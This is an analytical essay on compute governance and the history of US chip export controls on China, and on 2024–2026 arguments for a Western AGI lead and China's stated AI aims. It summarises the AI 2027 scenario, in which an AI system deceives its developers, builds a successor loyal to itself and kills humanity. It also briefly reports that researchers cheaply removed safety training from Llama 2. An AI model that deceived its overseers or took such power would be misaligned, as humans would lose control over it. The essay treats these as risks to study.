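A government that fears a rival country's AI development can try to slow it instead of slowing its own laboratories. From 2018 onwards, researchers looked for the part of AI development that a government could most easily control, and most settled on compute, the specialised chips and computing time needed to train and run AI models. On 7 October 2022 the American government issued a rule that cut China off from the most powerful AI chips. In doing so, it followed some of this research and ignored other parts.

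### Why chips

In 2011 Shulman and Armstrong thought inspectors would struggle to verify compliance with an AI treaty, because the research needed only skilled people and computers. By 2018 the best systems were neural networks, programs that learn from examples, and training them took large numbers of specialised chips. In *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Hwang argued that this hardware was easier to monitor and harder to hide than data or software.

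Few companies manufactured advanced chips. In 2016, the Taiwanese firm TSMC held 59 percent of the market for making chips to other companies' designs. China consumed 57 percent of the world's chips in 2014 but had about 6 percent of the most advanced chip factories in 2015. Hwang expected machine learning to become a flashpoint between the United States and China.

American officials had controlled exports of computing hardware before October 2022. Hwang describes a 2001 executive order under which the Commerce Department reviewed exports of fast computers to certain countries. In 2015 the Obama administration restricted sales of advanced processors to research sites linked to Tianhe-2, a Chinese supercomputer.

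The fullest statement of the case came later, from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Their nineteen names include Robert Trager, who had modelled races between states, and Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, who had studied cooperation between companies. They call the approach compute governance, and say that compute has four useful properties:

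- It is detectable. Training a leading model often takes thousands of chips in a large data centre that uses a lot of electricity.
- It is excludable. A seller can refuse to hand over a chip, whereas it is much harder to keep people from a data set, an algorithm or a trained model.
- It is quantifiable. Officials can count chips and measure how fast they are.
- Its supply chain is concentrated. A few firms dominate the design of AI chips, the machines that print them and the factories that make them.

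They estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations. Nvidia's H100 chip performs at most 990 trillion calculations a second, and they assume that a training run achieves 30 percent of that. At that rate, training GPT-4 would take about 19 million chip-hours, or 78 days on 10,000 chips. An official who knows how many chips a laboratory has can therefore estimate the largest model it could train.

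AI chips for data centres made up roughly one in 400,000 of the chips produced in 2022, so a government could monitor them without monitoring ordinary computers. It could use what it learned to steer chips towards safe projects, slow the whole field, enforce a treaty or hold back one country.

### The Center for Security and Emerging Technology

Much of the research on that last use came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Helen Toner helped start at Georgetown University in Washington in 2019. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, funded its launch with a $55 million grant. Its first director, Jason Matheny, had researched existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

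In January 2019, CSET (2019) told the Commerce Department, which was considering controls on AI exports, that democracies losing their lead in AI would pose substantial risks to national and global security. In CSET's *AI Chips* (2020), Saif Khan and Alexander Mann explained that software, data and algorithms were poor targets for government restrictions, which left hardware. Training a leading system on older AI chips would cost at least ten times as much as training it on the newest ones.

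They also thought China was weak in hardware. Khan (2019), in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, identified photolithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon with light, as a key constraint on China's advanced chipmaking. Only Dutch and Japanese companies sold the essential ones. Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, concluded that without American, Japanese and Dutch equipment, China would find it nearly impossible to build or maintain advanced chip factories for the foreseeable future.

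CSET did not recommend the policy that the government adopted in 2022. Its 2020 paper *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, by Carrick Flynn, called AI chips "not yet a promising target". Flynn reasoned that if the United States stopped selling chips to China before it stopped selling chipmaking machines, China would buy the machines and make its own chips, and the American advantage would disappear.

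A year later, Khan (2021) recommended in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* that the United States and its allies first deny China the most advanced machines, materials and software. They should then refuse chips only to particular users, such as the Chinese military, and for particular uses, such as designing nuclear weapons or AI surveillance, and "broadly permit chip exports to China for peaceful, commercial uses".

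This strategy depended on China buying its best chips abroad, which would give the sellers some influence over what it did with them. They would lose that influence if they stopped selling or if China learned to make its own.

### "As large of a lead as possible"

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created and Eric Schmidt chaired, issued its final report in March 2021. Matheny was a member. The panel wanted the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to refuse by default any licence to export advanced chipmaking tools to China, according to *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors* in The Financial Express. It also wanted to make official the long-standing practice of keeping China's chip industry two generations behind America's.

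In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, delivered on 16 September 2022, President Biden's national security adviser said that the "sliding scale" approach, under which the United States only had to stay a couple of generations ahead, was no longer enough. Sullivan (2022) wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips because they are the foundation for so much else. He also argued that export controls could impose costs on an adversary as well as prevent harm, and said that sanctions had left Russia's army using chips from dishwashers.

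In race-model terms, Sullivan was describing a leader trying to increase its lead by slowing the racer behind it. But he did not mention AGI. His reasons were economic and military, and he named computing, biotechnology and clean energy as the three families of technology that would matter most in the coming decade.

### Which chips the rules covered

Three weeks later, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published the rule. It required sellers to get a licence to export advanced chips to China, equipment for Chinese factories able to make them, or parts for Chinese supercomputers. The Bureau would deny applications by default. The rule applied to commercial buyers as well as the military, which was the main difference from Khan's plan. CSIS (2025) describes it as reversing nearly 30 years of trade policy.

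A chip needed a licence if it had a processing performance of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Processing performance is a chip's speed in trillions of calculations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation. Developers spread a large model over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so a slow connection wastes some of the chips' speed.

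Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training large models, performs 312 trillion 16-bit calculations a second. Its processing performance is therefore 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its connection runs at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so it met both conditions. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculates just as fast but fell outside the rule because its connection runs at 400 gigabytes a second.

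The Bureau later concluded that chips with the slower connection offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to CSIS. In October 2023 it stopped using connection speed as a criterion and required a licence for any data-centre chip with a processing performance of 4,800 or more. It set a lower threshold of 1,600 for chips with high performance for their size, because buyers could otherwise combine many small chips.

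| Nvidia chip | Processing performance | Connection (gigabytes a second) | Rule of October 2022 | Rule of October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | licence needed | licence needed |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | no licence | licence needed |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | licence needed | licence needed |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | no licence | licence needed |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | no licence | no licence |

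Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the second rule. For chips of its type, a lighter tier of restrictions started at a total processing performance of 2,400, and the H20 falls just below that. Its limited processing power makes it weak for training models, but its fast memory and connection make it good at inference, which is running models that have already been trained.

### Did AI-risk researchers shape the controls?

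Two critical accounts say that people worried about AI catastrophe pushed the United States into the export controls. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) traces the controls to a fashion in Washington for "choke point" technologies and to compute governance, an idea it says AI safety circles popularised. Transformer says the motive was partly fear of losing a race to AGI.

Several people from CSET went on to work in government. Matheny went from the Future of Humanity Institute to CSET, the Commission and the White House. The web page for Khan and Mann's work lists Tarun Chhabra as an author of a February 2020 CSET report. By 30 September 2022, a week before the rule, he was senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, according to the transcript of Brookings' *Global China* (2022). Ben Buchanan also moved from CSET to the White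 House. Transformer cites WIRED reporting that traces the key work on the controls to this group. Khan later worked on technology at the National Security Council and the Commerce Department.

The institutions also overlapped. The Future of Humanity Institute published *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021), which reviewed the US government's tools for shaping AI. Khan and Allan Dafoe were among its co-authors, and the acknowledgements thank Matheny, Flynn and Toner. Two years earlier, *Export Controls in the Age of AI* (Leung, Fischer and Dafoe, 2019) had discussed export controls for readers of the military affairs site War on the Rocks.

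None of this shows that concern about AI catastrophe motivated the controls. The Bureau said in October 2022 that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to make weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military decisions and to commit human rights abuses. CSET's published reasons were similar. Khan wrote in 2021 about arms races, surveillance and the security of American supplies. Sullivan's speech did not include either of the arguments a race modeller would have made, that a bigger lead gives the front-runner time to be careful or that it keeps a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage.

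The dates don't fit the AGI explanation well either. Transformer itself says that key officials became much more concerned about AGI after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, nearly eight weeks after the rule. Matheny had left the White House that summer to run RAND. The Cairo Review says the focus shifted from AI misuse in general to China in particular in 2021 and 2022, but CSET's researchers were already writing about China's chip supply in 2019.

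The evidence better supports the conclusion that CSET supplied a detailed map of the chip industry and several of the people who used it. The government then went further than CSET had publicly advised, for reasons defence officials had held since long before anybody worried about superintelligence. Some officials may have had AGI in mind and kept it out of the documents, but that is an inference from their earlier careers. In a later interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Sullivan said the administration's approach had been to "compete like hell" while managing the rivalry through diplomacy, and that this could survive the arrival of very powerful AI. He was speaking in hindsight, so the interview doesn't settle what he thought in 2022.

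### From the diffusion rule to the H200

The Biden administration kept tightening the rules until it left office. In December 2024 it added many Chinese companies to its blacklist and more tools to the controlled list. In January 2025 it published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which covered the whole world. Close allies could buy nearly as many chips as they liked, most other countries faced limits, and China and other countries under American arms embargoes stayed shut out. One purpose was to stop Chinese companies from getting the hardware through third countries. The framework also introduced the first controls on the weights of the most advanced models, the numbers that a model learns in training. (Transformer mistakenly lists weights among the items in the 2022 rule.)

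The Trump administration withdrew the framework in May 2025, just before companies had to comply with it. Its AI adviser, David Sacks, wanted the world to use American technology, and thought it better for Chinese AI systems to run on American chips than to give China more reason to make its own. His argument resembles Flynn's 2020 warning. Nvidia, which sells AI chips, agreed with Sacks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for tighter controls.

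The US government changed its policy on sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China several times in 2025. In April, *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, urged it to stop the exports, arguing that they breached the limits on Chinese supercomputers. Shortly afterwards, Nvidia disclosed that officials had restricted the exports over the same concern, and it later wrote off about $4.5 billion of inventory and purchase commitments. The administration reversed the restriction in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

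By then Chinese officials were objecting too. They summoned Nvidia over suspected security flaws in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it.

In December 2025, eight months after the government banned the H20, President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 percent of the revenue. The H200's processing performance is about 15,800, nearly seven times that of the H20, and the 2022 rule would have stopped its sale to China. In January 2026 the Bureau replaced its presumption of refusal with case-by-case decisions for chips of this class.

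The chip trade with China did not recover after sales were permitted. Nvidia's August 2026 forecast for the next quarter assumed no data-centre revenue from China, HotHardware reported. The forecast shows that Nvidia's managers were not counting on either government to allow sales, but it doesn't prove that no chips are arriving, because a company may leave uncertain sales out of a forecast.

### Smuggling, stockpiles and Chinese chips

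Sastry and colleagues listed three ways around the controls: smuggling, buying chips just below the limits, and renting computing time abroad. There is no reliable count of smuggled chips, but CNAS estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand had reached China in 2024, with a middle figure of 140,000. A data centre with 140,000 H100s could train GPT-4 in under a week, though smuggled chips go to many buyers. The range is too wide to show whether enforcement works.

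Chinese companies had time to stock up on chips legally between one set of rules and the next. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, mostly A800s, to get them before an expected ban.

The same happened with chipmaking machines. In 2021 Khan had wanted to deny China advanced immersion machines, but the Dutch government did not require export licences for them until September 2023, and Chinese factories bought many in the meantime. That month Huawei was selling a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, though Khan had put China's chipmaking at 14 nanometres two and a half years earlier.

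Making a good phone processor is easier than making millions of AI chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Kessler had an interest in defending the export controls, and his estimate is now more than a year old.

### Slowed or spurred?

The Cairo Review calls the controls a failure, citing Huawei's effort to rebuild the whole chip industry inside China and models such as DeepSeek's, which Chinese engineers trained despite the rules. It puts the cost to chip companies in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and counts China's limits on exports of rare earths and other critical minerals as part of that cost. The losses have not crippled the industry. Nvidia's quarterly revenue doubled to $96 billion by July 2026, according to Fortune.

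Supporters of the controls reply that Chinese laboratories would be closer to the American ones without them. Jack Clark, by then at Anthropic, said in May 2025 that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had "arbitrarily large amounts of compute". Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so Clark was not neutral.

Both sides are comparing the present with a world without the controls, which nobody can observe, and some of their evidence fits either view. Sastry and colleagues explain that better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, while the compute needed for the most advanced systems keeps rising. A country short of chips can therefore match last year's best model at low cost and still be unable to build next year's. This means a cheap and impressive Chinese model could be expected whether or not the controls were working.

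The claim that the controls spurred China to make its own chips also needs caution, because the government already wanted independence from foreign suppliers. Hwang describes a 2014 Chinese plan to lead the whole semiconductor industry by 2030, backed by $100 to $150 billion of public and private money, and by 2021 Khan put the subsidies at $15 billion a year. China's technology companies preferred Nvidia's products and had much less reason to want independence before 2022. Because a worse domestic chip was better than none, the controls probably changed these companies' behaviour more than the government's.

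Slowing China may not make the race safer. In the 2013 model, when all capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity. For example, with invented numbers, a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5 give a safety of 0.4. If controls widen the lead to 0.3, safety rises to 0.6, but if they also raise enmity to 0.75, safety falls back to 0.4. In this model, the controls improve safety only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity, and nobody has measured either.

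### How compute controls can go wrong

Sastry and colleagues published their paper sixteen months after the first rule, and much of it concerns the harm that control over chips could do. They warn that governments could use it to infringe civil liberties, prop up the powerful and entrench authoritarian regimes. Cloud companies' reports on their customers could also expose private or commercial secrets. If those reports leaked, rivals could learn how much a leading model costs to copy, which might make the race worse.

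Under one proposal, chips would not start a very large training run until several parties had approved it with digital signatures, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one authorised person to unlock them. This would stop a single reckless developer, but it would also give each party a veto over a technology that others want, and some might use it to block useful work.

Chip controls also miss some dangers that require little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than 1% of GPT-4's compute. With $200 and one chip, researchers removed the safety training from a version of Meta's downloadable Llama 2 model. Sastry and colleagues therefore recommend that governments leave small-scale computing alone, limit these controls to risks serious enough to justify acting in advance, protect privacy by technical means and regularly review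 the list of controlled chips.

They also worry about decoupling, in which China builds a supply chain with no American part in it. This would be very hard and take years, but each refusal to sell gives China more reason to do it. If China succeeds, the United States will lose its power to deny China chips. Inspectors would also find it harder to verify a future agreement, because they could no longer estimate China's compute from the sales records of a few companies in California and Taiwan.

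## The 2024 case for a Western lead

Officials defended the chip controls of October 2022 on ordinary military and economic grounds. In 2024 several people from the AI laboratories argued for keeping China behind because whoever reached superintelligence first might dominate everyone else. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on controlling superhuman systems, released the book-length *Situational Awareness* on 4 June. Sam Altman published an article in the Washington Post on 25 July, and Dario Amodei published an essay in October. In November a commission that advises Congress asked it to fund a race to AGI.

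Altman and Amodei run companies that would profit from such a race, and Lawfare reported that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his thesis. These financial interests are a reason to check their premises carefully, though they don't make the premises false.

### Why superintelligence would decide wars

Aschenbrenner makes the military argument most fully in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to provide billions of automated scientists, who might fit a century of military progress into less than ten years. He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much such a lead could matter. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31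 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

If a century of progress takes ten years, a state two or three years ahead would have weapons 20 to 30 years better than its rival's. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months might be enough if AI improves fast. Shulman and Armstrong made much the same calculation in 2011 with a three-month lead.

Aschenbrenner also claims that the leader could destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them. His examples are sensors that find submarines, mouse-sized drones that sabotage missiles, and factories that build thousands of interceptors for each missile. This claim is the least supported step in his argument. A nuclear power needs only a few surviving missiles to deter an attack, so these inventions would have to work almost perfectly, and he admits that nobody knows the limits of science.

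### Why China might catch up

In mid-2024 Aschenbrenner judged the best Chinese models to be level with those of second-tier American laboratories, but he expected this to change once the Chinese government "wakes up to AGI". Chinese factories could already make 7-nanometre chips, and he estimated that Huawei's AI chip cost two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance, which a determined government could afford. He thought electricity would limit the largest data centres more than chips would, and in the previous decade China had built about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total.

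American laboratories had better algorithms, an advantage he thought might soon matter as much as having a data centre 10 or even 100 times larger. But he thought their security was so poor that China could easily steal the algorithms. It might even steal a finished automated AI researcher and run its own intelligence explosion with less caution. He predicted in June 2024 that key secrets would leak within 12 to 24 months unless the laboratories locked them down.

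He gave no evidence that Beijing had decided to race for AGI. He reasoned that as AI revenue grew and companies planned trillion-dollar data centres, Chinese leaders would take notice just as American leaders would, and he recommended assuming that China would make a full effort.

### The argument as premises

Aschenbrenner accepts all eight of the following premises. The other writers rely on some of them.

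1. AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work could arrive within a few years. (Empirical)
2. A state that has it well before its rivals could dominate them, even if they have nuclear weapons. (Empirical)
3. China can catch up if the United States and its allies do nothing to stop it. (Empirical)
4. Building such AI in a hurry carries a serious risk of losing control of it. (Empirical)
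5. A world that the Chinese Communist Party dominates would be much worse than one that democracies lead, and might never recover. (Moral)
6. No treaty would hold while the two sides are close, because a cheat could win everything. (Strategic)
7. The democracies can lengthen their lead by securing their laboratories, building data centres at home and denying China chips. (Strategic)
8. A leader with time to spare will spend some of it on safety. (Strategic)

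The conclusion is that the democracies should gain a long lead and keep it.

Part of Aschenbrenner's moral case for a Western lead is that he doesn't know what the right values are, so he trusts systems in which people can argue, experiment and correct mistakes. He argues that a dictator with superintelligence could permanently stop them from doing so, because robot soldiers and police would never join a coup or a rebellion.

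He supports the claim about treaties by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. The arms agreements of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so a country that cheated by building a few hundred more would have gained little. An agreement to have none would be fragile, because the first country to cheat would have the only bombs. He thinks an AI agreement would be similarly fragile, since a country could gain a decisive lead in months through a secret programme.

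### Two reasons to want a lead

These premises support two arguments. One is that the democracies need to win in order to prevail over China. This argument doesn't depend on the premises about losing control or spending time on safety, so someone who thinks AI will be easy to control can accept it.

In the other argument, the democracies need to be ahead so that they can slow down. Aschenbrenner says that a developer may have to pause for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, or move a large share of its computing power from making AI more capable to making it safe, and that it can do this only if nobody is close behind. This argument depends on American developers being at least as careful as Chinese ones, since otherwise a long Chinese lead would serve safety just as well. It doesn't depend on the Chinese government being especially bad.

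Aschenbrenner makes both arguments, while the other 2024 texts mainly make the first. Both arguments support building a lead, but they conflict once there is one, because each month the leader spends on safety shortens its lead by a month. If the leader must finish 12 months ahead to be sure of prevailing, a 24-month lead leaves 12 months for safety and a two-month lead leaves none.

The timeline below starts when the leader's AI can do AI research without people. It assumes the leader pauses for six months, its rival never pauses, and nobody steals anything.

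| Month | With a 24-month lead | With a 2-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The leader pauses to test its system. | The leader pauses to test its system. |
| 2 | It is still testing and is 22 months ahead. | The rival draws level. |
| 6 | It finishes testing and is 18 months ahead. | It finishes testing and is 4 months behind. |
| 12 | It has had time for a second six-month pause and is still 12 months ahead. | It is still 4 months behind. |

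Aschenbrenner expects that a leader two months ahead would not pause at all, and would rush through the intelligence explosion out of fear. In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, a leader that can see its rivals is also only as careful as its lead allows. But that leader gains nothing by finishing further ahead, so it uses its whole lead for safety. A government that wants to dominate its rival benefits from every extra month of lead, so it might use none of its lead for safety.

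Once the United States is clearly going to win, Aschenbrenner wants it to offer China a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in return for rules on safety and on the spread of dangerous technology. He expects China to accept because it would have no better option. The offer would also serve American interests, because a desperate rival might attack American data centres.

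### Altman's two futures

Altman's article presented two possible futures, one in which the United States and its allies spread AI's benefits and one in which authoritarian governments use it to entrench and extend their power. He wrote that there was "no third option". Ma's *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat* (2024) lists the four steps he proposed: stronger security, far more data centres and power plants, clear policies on AI exports and foreign investment, and new institutions to set international norms.

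The dangers in Ma's account come from authoritarian governments, which, if they had the lead, could force companies to hand over users' data and could develop new cyberweapons. As Ma reports it, Altman's case argues for prevailing but does not argue that a lead buys time. In *What Sam Altman wants from Washington*, GZERO Media detected an undertone that the government should trust the industry to regulate itself. On the day the article appeared, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, replied in *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* that better cybersecurity and export controls would not be enough.

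Altman accepted that setting global norms would require talking to China, but his 2024 article still marked a clear change from OpenAI's 2018 Charter. The Charter's promise to stand aside applied to projects in any country, while the article distinguished between projects by the type of government they operated under.

### Amodei's entente

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) is mostly about the good that AI could do, but it also sets out a diplomatic plan for a Western lead. Amodei saw no reason to think that AI would favour democracy by itself, since it also improves propaganda and surveillance. He proposed an "entente strategy", a name he shared with a then-forthcoming RAND paper. A coalition of democracies would seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly and keeping chips and chipmaking tools from its adversaries.

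The coalition would then use its military superiority as a stick and a share in AI's benefits as a carrot, offered to every country that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the worst adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the contest and accepting the same bargain. Amodei hoped this might produce an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently in the stronger position.

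In Stafford and Trager's model, a leader offers a laggard a deal only while the laggard is close enough to be a threat. Amodei wants a gap so large that the adversary gives up, but a selfish coalition would then have little reason to share anything. His plan therefore works only if the coalition is generous or, like Aschenbrenner, fears sabotage.

The essay offers little guidance on how to avoid losing control of AI. Amodei later described it as depicting a civilisation that had already dealt with the risks, so its strategy is mainly a plan for prevailing over rivals. Soon after the essay appeared, Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for limits on AI, argued in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy went against America's own security interests.

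### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to advise it on trade and security with China, went further in its November 2024 annual report. Its leading recommendation was for Congress to set up and fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI, which it defined as AI at least as good as people in every area of thought.

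Despite the name, the Commission wanted private AI, cloud and data-centre companies to do the work under long-term government contracts, rather than a secret government laboratory. It also wanted the supplies they needed to get the highest priority in defence purchasing. Tomasik had predicted in 2013 that the military would confiscate the leading AI project, whereas the Commission proposed that the government fund private companies.

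The recommendation was the argument for prevailing in its purest form, since it set no safety conditions and made no offer to China. It came only five months after Aschenbrenner's manuscript, in which superintelligence becomes America's most important defence project, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). The Commission can only advise Congress, which did not create the programme. Still, an official body had quickly come to talk about a race to AGI, though Altman had presented similar ideas to some American officials years before.

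### The choice in AI 2027

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* with Scott Alexander and three colleagues. It is a month-by-month story about a leading American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's models early in 2027. By September, OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, does AI research so quickly that each week seems like a year to its copies. OpenBrain's researchers then find signs that Agent-4 is deceiving them, while DeepCent is about two months behind.

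A committee of company managers and government officials must decide whether to go on using Agent-4, and the story divides into two endings.

- **Race.** The committee keeps Agent-4 working and accepts fixes that only hide the warning signs. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4 itself. The new system wins people's trust and helps the United States to match China's military build-up. In 2030 the AIs kill nearly all of humanity with biological weapons.
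- **Slowdown.** The committee restricts Agent-4 and brings in outside researchers, who confirm that it is working against its makers. OpenBrain shuts it down and builds new systems whose reasoning people can read. The government keeps the lead over China by moving the computing power of other American companies to OpenBrain. The two countries reach an agreement in 2028.

At Agent-4's pace, a lead of two months, or about nine weeks, equals about nine years of research. By Aschenbrenner's reasoning, a lead that size might matter a great deal in a war. It could also help greatly with safety if people could trust the AI to do the safety research, but the AI's honesty is in doubt, and human researchers still have only nine weeks to check it. AI that speeds up research therefore increases a short lead's usefulness for winning much more than its usefulness for safety.

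The slowdown ending also departs from Aschenbrenner's plan because the leader does not start with a long lead. It gets room to slow down by merging American competitors, which a government can do without a treaty. Kokotajlo and colleagues said they did not endorse many of the choices in that ending, which leaves a handful of people with enormous power. The scenario is not evidence of how a real committee would vote, but it does show how little a committee could do with a two-month lead.

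### Millions of chips

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasoned about as well as some of the best American ones. Many people concluded that export controls had failed, and Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls might be speeding up China's progress. Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the controls mattered more than ever.

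He argued that DeepSeek fit the normal trend of falling costs. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling about fourfold a year, and DeepSeek had matched American models that were seven to ten months older. Developers spend such savings on smarter models, so the cost of training the best ones keeps rising. He expected AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything to require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027.

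If China could get millions of chips, both it and the United States would have such systems. Amodei doubted that this balance would last, since China could direct more of its talent and money to military uses. If China could not get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have the systems. Their lead might be temporary, but it could last if their AI helped them build better AI.

Amodei argued that smugglers could hide a billion dollars' worth of chips, but not ten or a hundred billion. CNAS's estimate of smuggling in 2024 fits this so far, since even its highest figure is below a million chips. The argument is weaker against a country that makes its own chips. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, noticed another gap: Amodei never mentioned that DeepSeek had published its model for anyone to download.

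In a footnote, Amodei said the aim was to deny China military dominance, and that the Chinese should share in AI's medical and scientific benefits. The essay does not discuss losing control of AI or using the lead to slow down.

### The lead as a buffer

Amodei made the other argument a year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He rejected the view that AI will inevitably, or even probably, turn against people, but called misalignment (AI pursuing aims its makers didn't intend) "a real risk with a measurable probability". He also conceded that taking time to build AI carefully conflicts with democracies' need to stay ahead.

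He saw chip controls as a way to reconcile the two. He argued that autocracies would fall a few years behind without advanced chips and the tools to make them, and that democracies could "spend" that buffer on building AI more carefully. Laws and industry standards would restrain the race among their own companies. He thought democracies could use the buffer only once, and for only a few years, because China would eventually make its own chips.

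He did not believe in stopping AI development because, he wrote, the autocracies would carry on even if every company in the democracies stopped, and nobody could enforce an agreement with them. He made a partial exception for biological weapons, because even dictators fear bioterrorism.

Amodei put the Chinese Communist Party first among those who might use AI to seize power, and democratic governments second. He wanted to arm democracies with AI but forbid them to use it for mass surveillance or propaganda at home. According to The Decoder, his central demand was that democracies use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. This qualifies the moral premise, because a democracy that wins the race might not remain democratic.

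In July 2026 he called for mandatory safety testing and tighter chip controls on China (Axios, *AI's manifesto war*, 2026). In September he asked the whole industry to coordinate its pace.

### A different kind of winning

The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. Its title uses the language of 2024, but the plan describes a race to build the largest AI "ecosystem" and sets no goal of reaching AGI first. The three officials who signed the introduction, including Secretary of State Marco Rubio and David Sacks, wrote that the country with the largest ecosystem would set the world's standards and gain the economic and military rewards. The plan calls for exporting the full range of American AI technology, from chips and models to applications and standards, to countries willing to join an American alliance.

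The plan still addressed the older concerns by recommending better enforcement of chip controls, including checks on where exported chips end up, and research into how AI systems work and how to control them. But it made no case for the United States to build a lead and then use it for safety.

This race has no finish line, and a company that delays a product by six months loses customers but might win them back. The plan is therefore closer to China's 2017 AI plan than to *Situational Awareness*. Both governments wanted large industries and influence over standards.

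The two meanings of winning lead to opposite advice about selling chips to China. If winning means that the world runs on American technology, a Chinese company buying from Nvidia is a gain, as Sacks has argued. If it means reaching superintelligence first, the same sale helps China catch up. In his 2026 essay, Amodei mocked the idea that America wins by "spreading our tech stack around the world". He compared selling chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then boasting that Boeing had made the casings.

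## Whether China is racing to build AGI

The 2024 essays largely assumed that China would make a determined effort to reach AGI. There are three separate questions here: what the Chinese government wants, what Chinese laboratories want, and how close the laboratories are. A government may care little about AGI while a company under its rule tries to build it, or it may badly want AGI but lack the chips.

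### What the government has written

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, held its first study session on AI since 2018. According to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi Jinping told members that China had to "win superiority" in AI by mastering basic theory, advanced chips and software. He also wanted the work to be "strongly oriented toward applications", and called for early-warning and emergency systems because AI brings "unprecedented risks". The official summary does not mention AGI.

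Four months later the government issued its AI+ Initiative, a plan to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, welfare, government and foreign cooperation. Its main targets, in the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), are for adoption. Smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) are to reach a "penetration rate" of over 70 percent by 2027 and over 90 percent by 2030. The State Council also wanted advanced research, including new model designs and breakthroughs in very large computing clusters. But the initiative doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, as Transformer points out.

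The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature passed in March 2026, mentions AGI. After a list of technologies to encourage, it includes the phrase 探索通用人工智能发展路径, which a LessWrong post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, translates as "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. One LessWrong commenter said the term had been in Chinese AI plans since 2017. Another answered that a five-year plan matters more because its priorities usually affect which provincial leaders win promotion.

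The writer Johanna Costigan noted in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) that the government's 2026 annual work report left out AGI. She concluded that officials see AGI as a longer-term goal, not pressing enough for the one-year plan. Like Transformer, she reads 通用人工智能 as "general-purpose" AI.

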